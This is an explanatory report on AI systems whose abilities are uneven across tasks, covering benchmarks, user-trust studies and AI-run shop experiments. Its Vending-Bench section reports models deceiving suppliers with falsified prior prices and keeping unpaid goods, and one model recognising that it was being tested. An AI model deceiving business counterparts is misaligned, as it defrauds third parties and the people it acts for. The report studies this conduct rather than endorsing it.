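# How to assess and trust AI systems whose abilities are uneven across tasks

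## What it means for an AI system's abilities to be uneven

An AI system has uneven abilities when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from that of people. Most writers call this jaggedness, or jagged intelligence. It makes it hard to decide what work to give the system, because success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another, even one that looks much easier.

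By December 2026, AI models were reported to have solved famous problems in mathematics, yet they lost money running small businesses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, had just alarmed many people in the industry. In May, according to OpenAI, one of its models had settled the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. But when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of things, let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run fifteen small businesses with real money, all fifteen made a loss (*Make Me a Million-Bench*). Models do better in simulated trade. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, leading models end a year of running an imaginary vending machine with thousands of dollars. The comparison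 between mathematics and business is loose because the models that did the mathematics were not necessarily the ones that ran the businesses.

### The basic terms

Suppose the managers of a chain of kitchenware shops are deciding whether an AI system may analyse sales, write to suppliers and set prices. (The chain and all its figures are invented.) They start with sales analysis, collecting 200 questions about last year's figures, with the right answers and a rule for marking. A fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule is called a *benchmark*, and a single question in it, such as which product sold worst in March, is an *item*.

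The system gets 184 items right. This is its *performance*, meaning its score on those tasks under those conditions. The score might well have been different with a different prompt or without a spreadsheet program. The managers want to know about the system's *ability* (many writers say capability), an underlying property that nobody observes directly. Here, the ability is something like skill at reading sales data. The managers infer it from the score and use it to predict how the system will do on next month's questions.

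Suppose the chain's twelve analysts take the same test and average 150. That average is a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. It applies only to those twelve, and analysts elsewhere may be better or worse. Now suppose the answers to nearly all the questions were in the bottom row of the spreadsheet. The 184 would then mostly reflect skill at finding the bottom row, and the test would have poor *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

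### The inference that fails

If a newly hired analyst had scored 184, the managers would probably go further and let her write to a supplier. This would be reasonable, because people who are good at one mental task are more likely than average to be good at another. Nearly all working adults also share some basic abilities. A woman who can analyse a year of sales can almost certainly remember what she ordered yesterday and notice that she has paid an invoice twice. Interviewers don't test for these abilities because she could hardly have got through school and a first job without them.

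An AI system reached its 184 in a different way, which does not guarantee that it has the easier skills. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the same difference, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who holds that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem has no easy fix. The system may have many of the easy skills, but each one needs its own evidence. Users also get little warning of where the gaps are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if people cannot tell which of the two a task falls into.

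People's abilities are uneven too. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that no person is equally good at everything, and that even averages over many people have peaks and valleys. Under their definition, a model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth, and so does a model that is worse than people by the same margin at everything. Jaggedness therefore depends on how a model's pattern of abilities compares with people's, and it can change when either pattern does.

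In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's own scores spread.) Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so the gap between the two scores shrank by about 40% within one generation. The human average in mathematics came from experts, and a baseline of ordinary adults would have made both models look more uneven. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) grants that people are jagged relative to each other, but warns that AI may be jagged "in an alien way which our institutions are not built to handle". The kitchenware chain's interviews and references are institutions of that sort, because they rely on applicants being human.

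### Where the idea came from

Researchers noticed that machines' abilities were uneven long before they had a word for it. Morris and colleagues trace the observation to Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that machines could outdo people at some demanding tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. Low-level perception took far more computation than high-level reasoning. Morris and colleagues also cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

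A September 2023 paper on a field experiment with management consultants introduced the term "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that look about as hard. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied within minutes with a link to it, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across it before. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

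Karpathy's claim was stronger than the paper's. The consultants' frontier separated tasks that seemed similarly difficult, whereas Karpathy described models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail at what he called "very dumb problems", such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. His post, *Jagged Intelligence* (2024), also describes models making senseless moves at tic-tac-toe and ChatGPT-4o counting only two r's in "barrier". He explicitly compared models with people from the start. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, both "by human standards", and that "it’s not always obvious which is which".

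By February 2026 the term had reached official assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries, calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI "jagged". Its examples include systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space. Irrelevant information in a mathematics problem could lower accuracy significantly, and a small error or a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a longer task. The report links this unevenness to an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real use. It attributes the gap to outdated and narrow tests and to contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data.

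That list included mathematics that needs novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, but OpenAI's geometry result came three months later. In November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's newest public model, that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He found gaps in taste and judgement, and doubted that the model could run a business alone. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model took minutes to correct each fault once Mollick had complained, but it detected none of them itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study published that month of how far the company's coding agents speed up AI research, is subtitled "The jagged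 frontier".

A list of specific failures goes out of date within months. For example, a buyer who learned in 2024 that models miscount letters can infer very little from that about a model sold today.

### Proposed causes

The most common explanation for uneven abilities is that developers can reward some tasks more easily than others. During 2025, a training stage called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became standard. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works for mathematics and code, but there is no such program to check whether a letter to a supplier is tactful. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* argues that this is why models "spike" close to the checkable subjects, and adds that the new stage used computing power that laboratories had intended for general training.

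Consistent with this, Bengio and colleagues report that reasoning models, which are produced by this kind of training, improved most in mathematics, coding and science. But they also note that most of the evidence on reasoning methods comes from mathematics and programming. Automatic checkers make a subject easy both to reward and to measure, so the pattern may partly reflect where researchers looked for gains. However, Salesforce's AI researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models brought an improvement of about 30% on SIMPLE, their set of easy questions, perhaps because such models can double-check their work. The training may therefore reduce some unevenness as well as cause some. Settling the question would require training two copies of a model that differ only in this stage, then comparing them on work far from mathematics and code.

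The explanation that uneven abilities come from the choice of training data has better support, at least for languages and cultures. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in those with little digital text, and a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Both results fit this explanation, since the models were weaker where text is scarce. The evidence outside language is thin. Anonymous online notes titled *Jagged Intelligence* give a plausible but second-hand account, credited to Karpathy, that the jump in chess skill between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 looked like an effect of scale but came largely from someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data.

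Some failures may come from a missing part. A language model can only take into account a limited stretch of text at one time, called its context window, and it loses anything that drops out unless another component stores it. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which set up the café, suspected that the manager had no record of old orders once they fell out of its context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI manager in a San Francisco shop also lost track of a staff policy it had written. These diagnoses come from observers, but Petersson's would be easy to test by giving the system a running list of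 past orders and checking whether it still orders too many gloves. If she is right, the remedy needs no retraining, although forgotten orders would not fully explain why the manager bought an ingredient the café didn't use. Weak perception may similarly explain the trouble with counting objects, but that fault probably lies inside the model, where a buyer cannot fix it.

Karpathy also argues more broadly that evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, while developers shape models to imitate text, collect rewards in puzzles and win votes from users, so the two should differ. Coey calls a similar explanation the standard answer and doubts that it is sufficient. AI has steadily caught up on recognising faces, producing language and reasoning about other people, all of which evolution rewarded in us. Different origins explain why human and AI abilities differ, but they don't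 reliably predict where the next gap will be.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to build a theory of why abilities are uneven. They treat training as a limited budget divided among abilities. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly, which affects many abilities at once. An ability's share of a step, *E*ᵢ, is the size of the step's immediate effect on that ability divided by the sum of the sizes of its effects on all abilities, so the shares add up to one. Shu and Wei weight each share by how far the step moves the parameters, then add up the weighted shares over all of training to get the ability's total allocation, *W*ᵢ. The allocations add up to a fixed budget, *B*, so a larger allocation to one ability leaves less for the rest. From this they derive that a persistently uneven allocation produces uneven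 gains, unless abilities share so much structure that training one also improves another.

Shu and Wei's conclusion follows only if abilities gain nearly the same amount per unit of budget, which their assumptions don't require. If arithmetic receives two units and gains one point per unit, while planning receives one unit and gains two points, both abilities improve equally despite the uneven split. Their related claim about trade-offs is also weaker than it sounds. Spending more on one ability lowers the minimum gain they can guarantee for the others, but those abilities may still gain more than that minimum. The theory makes predictions that a laboratory could check, for instance that uneven shares of the budget early in training predict uneven abilities later, but until someone checks them, it is only a way of describing the problem.

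The closest thing to a controlled demonstration of uneven abilities is a very small experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026), which uses a game with two layers of skill. Each board holds four records, and each record puts a mass into one of five slots. The lower skill is adding up the mass in each slot. The upper skill is predicting the next board's category, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and a setting carried over from earlier boards. Tsiokos trained small networks only on the prediction, then fitted a simple classifier to their internal states to see which totals it could recover. The classifier was right 97–98% of the time for slot 1 and 5–10% of the time for the other slots.

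A person who can total slot 1 can also total slot 2, but these networks learned to add only where the higher skill required it. They had the higher skill without the general lower skill a person would have. Averages hid this gap, because the predicted probabilities were almost exactly right across ordinary play. On some specially constructed sequences, however, they were off by about 0.25, as large an error as getting the carried-over setting completely wrong. Patchy addition explained only part of the problem, since some failures remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals. Tsiokos does not test whether large language models acquire their own lower skills in this piecemeal way.

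## How people misjudge an uneven system from a few encounters

Most people find out what an AI system can do by using it. The kitchenware managers might spend an afternoon asking it about last year's sales, having it draft a letter to a glass supplier and getting five sensible prices from it, then conclude that it can do all three jobs. This is a poor test of an uneven system. Suppose the system gets one price in ten badly wrong. The managers would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five good prices and seeing no problem with its pricing.

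One good result also doesn't mean that the system will manage the same job tomorrow. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment and reports that several looked excellent on one run and failed outright on another, so anyone who tried those models once could have ranked them among the best. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that small changes in phrasing or formatting can also flip a result. Newcomers also tend to be forgiving. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users of AI agents were charitable even when tasks failed, perhaps partly because of the novelty.

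### The consultants' experiment

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report the final results of the 2023 experiment that introduced that phrase. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, whose results could affect their bonuses. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after brief training in using it.

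About half the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave the unaided group an average score of 4.38 out of 10, the group given only GPT-4 5.68, and the group given both GPT-4 and training 5.86. On average, the AI users also completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster.

The others had to tell a fictitious company which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but crucial details were in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus training. The AI users spent less time on the case and wrote more persuasive reports. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, graders who had not seen the right answer scored those with AI well over a point higher for coherence,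 so a client would have had less reason to doubt the bad advice.

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the firm's own account of the experiment, reports that many participants found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. It also reports signs that consultants trusted GPT-4 too little on the shoe task, where their answers ranked around 17 percentile points lower for every 10% they diverged from its draft. Candelon and colleagues conclude that people trust the tool too little where it is strong and too much where it is weak. The evidence for too little trust is thinner, because it is a correlation and weaker consultants may have edited more.

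The drop in correct answers, 19 percentage points on average, shows that an AI system can make capable people worse at their own job. How often this happens is still unknown, because the researchers tested only one task of this kind and adjusted it beforehand until GPT-4's first answer was reliably wrong. A model from 2026 might well solve the case. But the consultants' behaviour is harder to dismiss as outdated, because they could have got the right answer by ignoring the tool, and most of the unaided group got it.

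### Guessing from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extend their trust from one task to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task.

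For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did revise their estimate, they did so consistently enough that a small language model trained on their responses could predict which pairs would have an effect. It predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Some of the revisions were mistaken. People who saw a model solve a problem about income and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. In another case, a model correctly tracked football players swapping positions but failed on a nearly identical question.

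This way of generalising can give a better system a higher error rate in use. Suppose an old system gets 95% of the kitchenware chain's sales questions right, 50% of its letters and 30% of its prices, while a new one gets 98%, 90% and 60% (all invented figures). The old system's first letter is so bad that the managers use it only for sales questions, where it makes 5 mistakes in 100 jobs. The new one's first letter is good, so they give it 100 jobs of each kind, and it makes 2 + 10 + 40 = 52 mistakes in 300, or about 17%. Its error rate is more than three times the old system's, even though it is better at all three tasks. It also gets far more jobs right, so the choice between them depends on how much a wrong price costs the chain.

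Vafa and colleagues build that cost into their measure. For each question, the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's estimated probability that it is right, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. They average the score over many pairs of questions and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a person uses the model whenever success seems more likely than not. With α = 99, the person needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 came first of eight models in the first case, with 0.569, and last in the second, with 0.379.

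The likely reason is that a stronger model gets more of the observed questions right, which raises people's expectations for other questions, including those it will get wrong. But the reversal is slight. At the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and with only 500 sampled pairs of questions, their order may be partly due to chance. When α is that large, the score depends almost entirely on how far people trust the wrong answers. The scores imply that people gave every model, weak or strong, a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions it then got wrong, which seems more worrying than GPT-4 ranking last.

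Later studies using different methods support the general picture. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the answers so they could set the system's accuracy on each task. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate of the system's accuracy was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

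Biswas and colleagues treat starting fresh on each task as the rational approach. That is too strict for real systems, whose abilities may well be related to some degree. Users go wrong when they carry over more from one task to another than the relation justifies, and they have no easy way of knowing how much it justifies. The result also qualifies the finding that most single answers change nothing, since a longer run of experience did affect expectations about a different kind of work.

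### What looks easy to people

A cautious user might give the system only easy tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this is safe. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families addition problems, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They used a survey to place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, based on how often respondents expected an average person to fail.

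Human judgments of difficulty were a useful guide, since models generally made more mistakes on items that people thought harder. But even easy items were not reliably safe. Models still failed on some of the easiest ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Easy science questions were an exception, with almost perfect results. The newer models in the study were also less likely to decline to answer. Where an early model had produced nothing usable, a later one tended to give a plausible wrong answer, which made the failure harder to notice.

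In a second survey, participants marked the models' answers as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which the models made few errors and people caught them. They found one only for easy additions and, across a wider range, for anagrams, which are simple to check. On other tasks, people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard.

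Most of these participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Salesforce's finding that reasoning models do better on easy questions suggests that the lack of a safe zone may be partly specific to the generation of models studied. Checking answers may stay difficult with newer models if their remaining faults are in taste and judgement, as Mollick found with Fable 5.2, because such faults are harder to spot than a wrong sum.

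Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear evidence that failures on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than failures on hard ones, although they had predicted this. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Easy failures did lower a separate survey measure of how useful people expected AI to be, so the evidence is mixed.

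Someone who expected the observed success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Actual bids were lower, and they fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Some of that is reasonable caution, because participants had to write their own prompts. Still, they seem to have underused a tool that had just succeeded nine times out of ten, and to have responded weakly to evidence.

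People can also misjudge how much a system helps with easy work, even when it makes no mistakes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that they overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, such as finding another word for "enjoy" or explaining in two sentences how to boil an egg. Typing these requests may take about as long as doing the tasks without AI.

### Attempts to correct users' expectations

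In a session of about 30 minutes, the trained consultants saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, were cautioned against relying on it heavily for problem-solving, and practised with it. They then did worse than the consultants who had no training (60% against 70.6%). Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the warning came with tips on using the tool, which may have encouraged people to use it more. The experiment therefore cannot show that warnings do harm, but it gives no sign that people benefit from a general warning, which leaves them to work out when the model is failing.

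Displaying the system's confidence beside each answer would be more specific. It can help only if the confidence is calibrated, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. It could plausibly affect reliance, since Biswas and colleagues found that people decide whether to accept an answer mainly by how accurate they think the system is. Direct evidence is scarcer. Anthis and colleagues note that some researchers have tried highlighting the uncertain parts of generated text or code, but they consider it unsettled what drives reliance in such work. The refusals that Zhou and colleagues studied were a crude signal of confidence, and they were a poor one because models did not refuse much more often as their errors became more frequent.

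Practice with feedback improves people's expectations, but too slowly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their estimates about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose the kitchenware managers expect 80% of prices to be right, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already checked ten prices and found eight good. They then check ten more and find two good. Counting the imagined ten, 10 out of 20 prices were good, so they should now expect 50%. If they adjusted by only half that much, they would still expect 65%. Keeping a written tally would fix this with little effort. Because people carry expectations over from one task to another, the practice also has to be on pricing, and somebody has to know what a good price would have been.

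Morris and colleagues favour publishing profiles of each model's strengths and weaknesses, for instance on the system cards for new releases, so that users can adjust their trust to the task. They concede that these profiles may confuse people and may need public education and careful design to work. Choosing the categories is part of the difficulty. A profile of ten or twenty mental abilities is short, but a shopkeeper may not see what a low memory score means for reordering stock. Practical skills are easier to understand, but one European list has about 14,000 of them.

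*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of published profiles. In the experiment, 162 people saw a page about a GPT or Claude model, with scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, and the rest saw the page of a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. Before trying their model, people who had seen a stronger model's page rated its intelligence 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and those who had seen a weaker model's page rated it 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. In the most open-ended task, inventing funny acronyms, people who had seen a stronger model's page also submitted answers about twice as close to the model's wording.

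The quality of people's work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model they actually had, not on the page, and it did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Changes in opinion were related to whether the model had met expectations and how confident people felt working with it. All of these measures are self-reported, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. A published profile can evidently shape expectations, and the effect of a wrong one does not quickly disappear with use. The study leaves open whether a correct profile leads to better decisions, because the page gave overall scores without showing which tasks the model would fail, and participants had to use the model for every task instead of choosing when to use it.

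### Benchmarked and perceived unevenness

Morris and colleagues distinguish the unevenness that developers measure on benchmarks from the unevenness that users perceive. The two can differ because users write worse prompts than testers, because the product's interface hinders them, or because the benchmark does not resemble their work. The two can also differ because users misread their own experience, as the experiments show. These invented figures for the kitchenware chain therefore show what staff get from the system separately from what they believe they get.

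| Work | Benchmark score | Success rate in staff's hands | Success rate staff believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales analysis | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Letters to suppliers | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| Pricing | 85% | 60% | 90% |

The system looks fairly even on the benchmarks but has a serious weakness in pricing when it is used. The staff think it is uneven, but they mistakenly believe the weakness is in letters, perhaps because of one embarrassing letter and a lucky first week of prices, so they will rewrite good letters and let bad prices through. A single number for overall unevenness, such as the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose, could be the same for the last two columns.

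The gaps need different fixes. Asking staff how good the system is fills in only the last column, so the managers also need a marked sample of finished work. If the marked letters are good, the staff need to see the results. For pricing, the managers could have a skilled user try the chain's own cases with better prompts and full cost data. A success rate near 85% would suggest that the gap comes from how staff use the system, whereas another 60% would suggest that the benchmark's pricing tasks are easier than the chain's.

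## A test case: economic reasoning in systems that excel at mathematics

The kitchenware chain's pricing example is invented, but real AI systems show a similar gap between benchmark results and practical use in economics. Researchers have given them economics exam questions and put them in charge of shops. One family of models allows a fairly direct comparison with mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The same model ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with $15,515, about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong player could make. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales from the five real businesses it started.

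Whether that amounts to poor economic reasoning depends on what "economic reasoning" means. It can mean answering textbook questions, such as how a tax on steel affects the price of pans. It can mean choosing consistently among listed options whose values are given. Or it can mean running a business over time, when the system has to find the options, estimate their values and remember its earlier decisions.

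### Set choices and textbook questions

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) breaks decision-making into 64 "elements", small skills for which economic theory supplies a right answer. Some are plain arithmetic or probability. Others test consistency, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, or whether it avoids the sunk cost fallacy of continuing a project only because money has already been spent on it. In an invented sunk cost question, a shop has spent $5,000 on a display, needs another $3,000 to finish it and expects it to bring in $2,000. The right answer is to stop, because finishing the display would cost more than it would bring in, and the $5,000 is gone either way.

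The questions ranged in difficulty from grade 1 to grade 13. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, was the best of the 14 models tested. It was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7. But from grade 9, where it had to find the best reply to another player's move, it did no better than guessing.

STEER also includes a measure of unevenness. Raman and colleagues mapped which simpler elements each harder one depends on. For a harder element *s*, they add up

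*g*(*s*) − *g*(*x*)

over every component *x* on which the model does worse than on *s* itself, where *g* is the model's margin over random guessing. Suppose a model beats guessing by 40 points on a pricing game and by 60, 25 and 10 points on three skills that the game requires (invented figures). The total is 15 + 30 = 45. A total of zero would mean that no component was weaker than the whole. Raman and colleagues treat a high total as a warning that the model could fail if someone put the same problem in different terms. The map also helps after a failure, since a tester can work backwards to see which component let the model down.

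In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) divided the textbook economics of supply and demand into 58 elements and generated multiple-choice questions for more than half of them. They wrote templates with blanks for the numbers, then had a language model reword each template for up to ten subject areas, such as medicine or sport, and five points of view. This makes new questions easy to generate, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

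One of their question forms is "How much labor is needed to maximize profit?" An invented item of that form might go as follows. A workshop that uses *L* hours of labour a day makes 10√*L* pans, sells them at $12 each and pays $15 an hour. The options are 4, 16, 36 and 64 hours. Daily profit is 120√*L* − 15*L*, which is highest when an extra hour adds exactly $15 of sales:

60/√*L* = 15, so *L* = 16, and profit is $240.

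A model can get this right without any economics by calculating the profit for each option ($180, $240, $180 and $0) and picking the largest. Raman and colleagues found that models often worked from the answer choices like this. They also found "near-miss" answers, where a model solved a simpler or different problem. An example here would be 64 hours, the point at which the workshop breaks even. A shop manager doesn't have a list of four prices that includes the right one, so a good score on these items may overstate how well a model would set prices.

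Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, and even most of the large ones did badly on at least a few elements. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently miscalculated deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax or price limit prevents worthwhile trades. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored highest on every element tested. Changing the subject area or point of view of a question made little difference, so a model that can solve a pricing problem about medical devices can usually solve a similar one about saucepans.

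These results are out of date, since neither study covers a model from 2026. Most of the textbook questions are applied calculus with checkable answers, the kind of work on which reasoning models have improved most. A model that scores 97.6% on research-level mathematics is unlikely to still get deadweight loss wrong. Models have also improved at running a business, but less evenly.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

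In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the company's chat system to talk to customers, who were Anthropic staff. It could also search the web and keep notes.

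Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money. Anthropic reported that an employee's joke about tungsten cubes set off a craze for metal objects, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what they cost, so it sold some of them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

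Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, take payment before ordering and keep customer records. Its instructions also required it to check price and delivery time before answering a request, which usually made its quotes higher and its delivery dates later, but more realistic. In this phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

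Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. If a kitchenware chain had one copy of a model approve prices set by another copy, the check would probably be weak.

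The second phase cannot show which change helped most, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and its staff were also getting tired of haggling. The procedures and the tools that displayed costs are plausible candidates because they address the most expensive mistakes. Some weaknesses remained. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius also offered to pay an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge.

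### A simulated year of vending

A real shop cannot be rerun from the same starting point, so Andon Labs also tests models in simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. It goes bankrupt if it misses the fee more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

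By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. It had recognised the test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a set price elasticity, a number for how strongly sales respond to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks risk aversion explains only part of the low score, and 新智元 also reports weak bargaining and poor memory.

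A model can also reach a high balance by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. GPT-6 Sol, whose balance of $14,428 was close to Astra's, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. The managers of the kitchenware chain would not want a model to send letters like these in the chain's name, however much money they saved.

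The balance also leaves out the cost of the model. A simulated year costs about $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so subtracting the fees reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

### New businesses with real money

Assessments of an AI manager can depend heavily on when they are made, as with the Stockholm café where the AI bought 3,000 rubber gloves. After two weeks, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café favourably in its title. Four months later, the café and Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco were both running at a loss, according to technews's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company. Curiosity may have helped early sales, but rent and wages continue after it fades. A human manager might also have lost money on the same lease. Technews adds that the best models could run real vending machines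 at a profit by the end of 2025, which fits the results of Project Vend's second phase.

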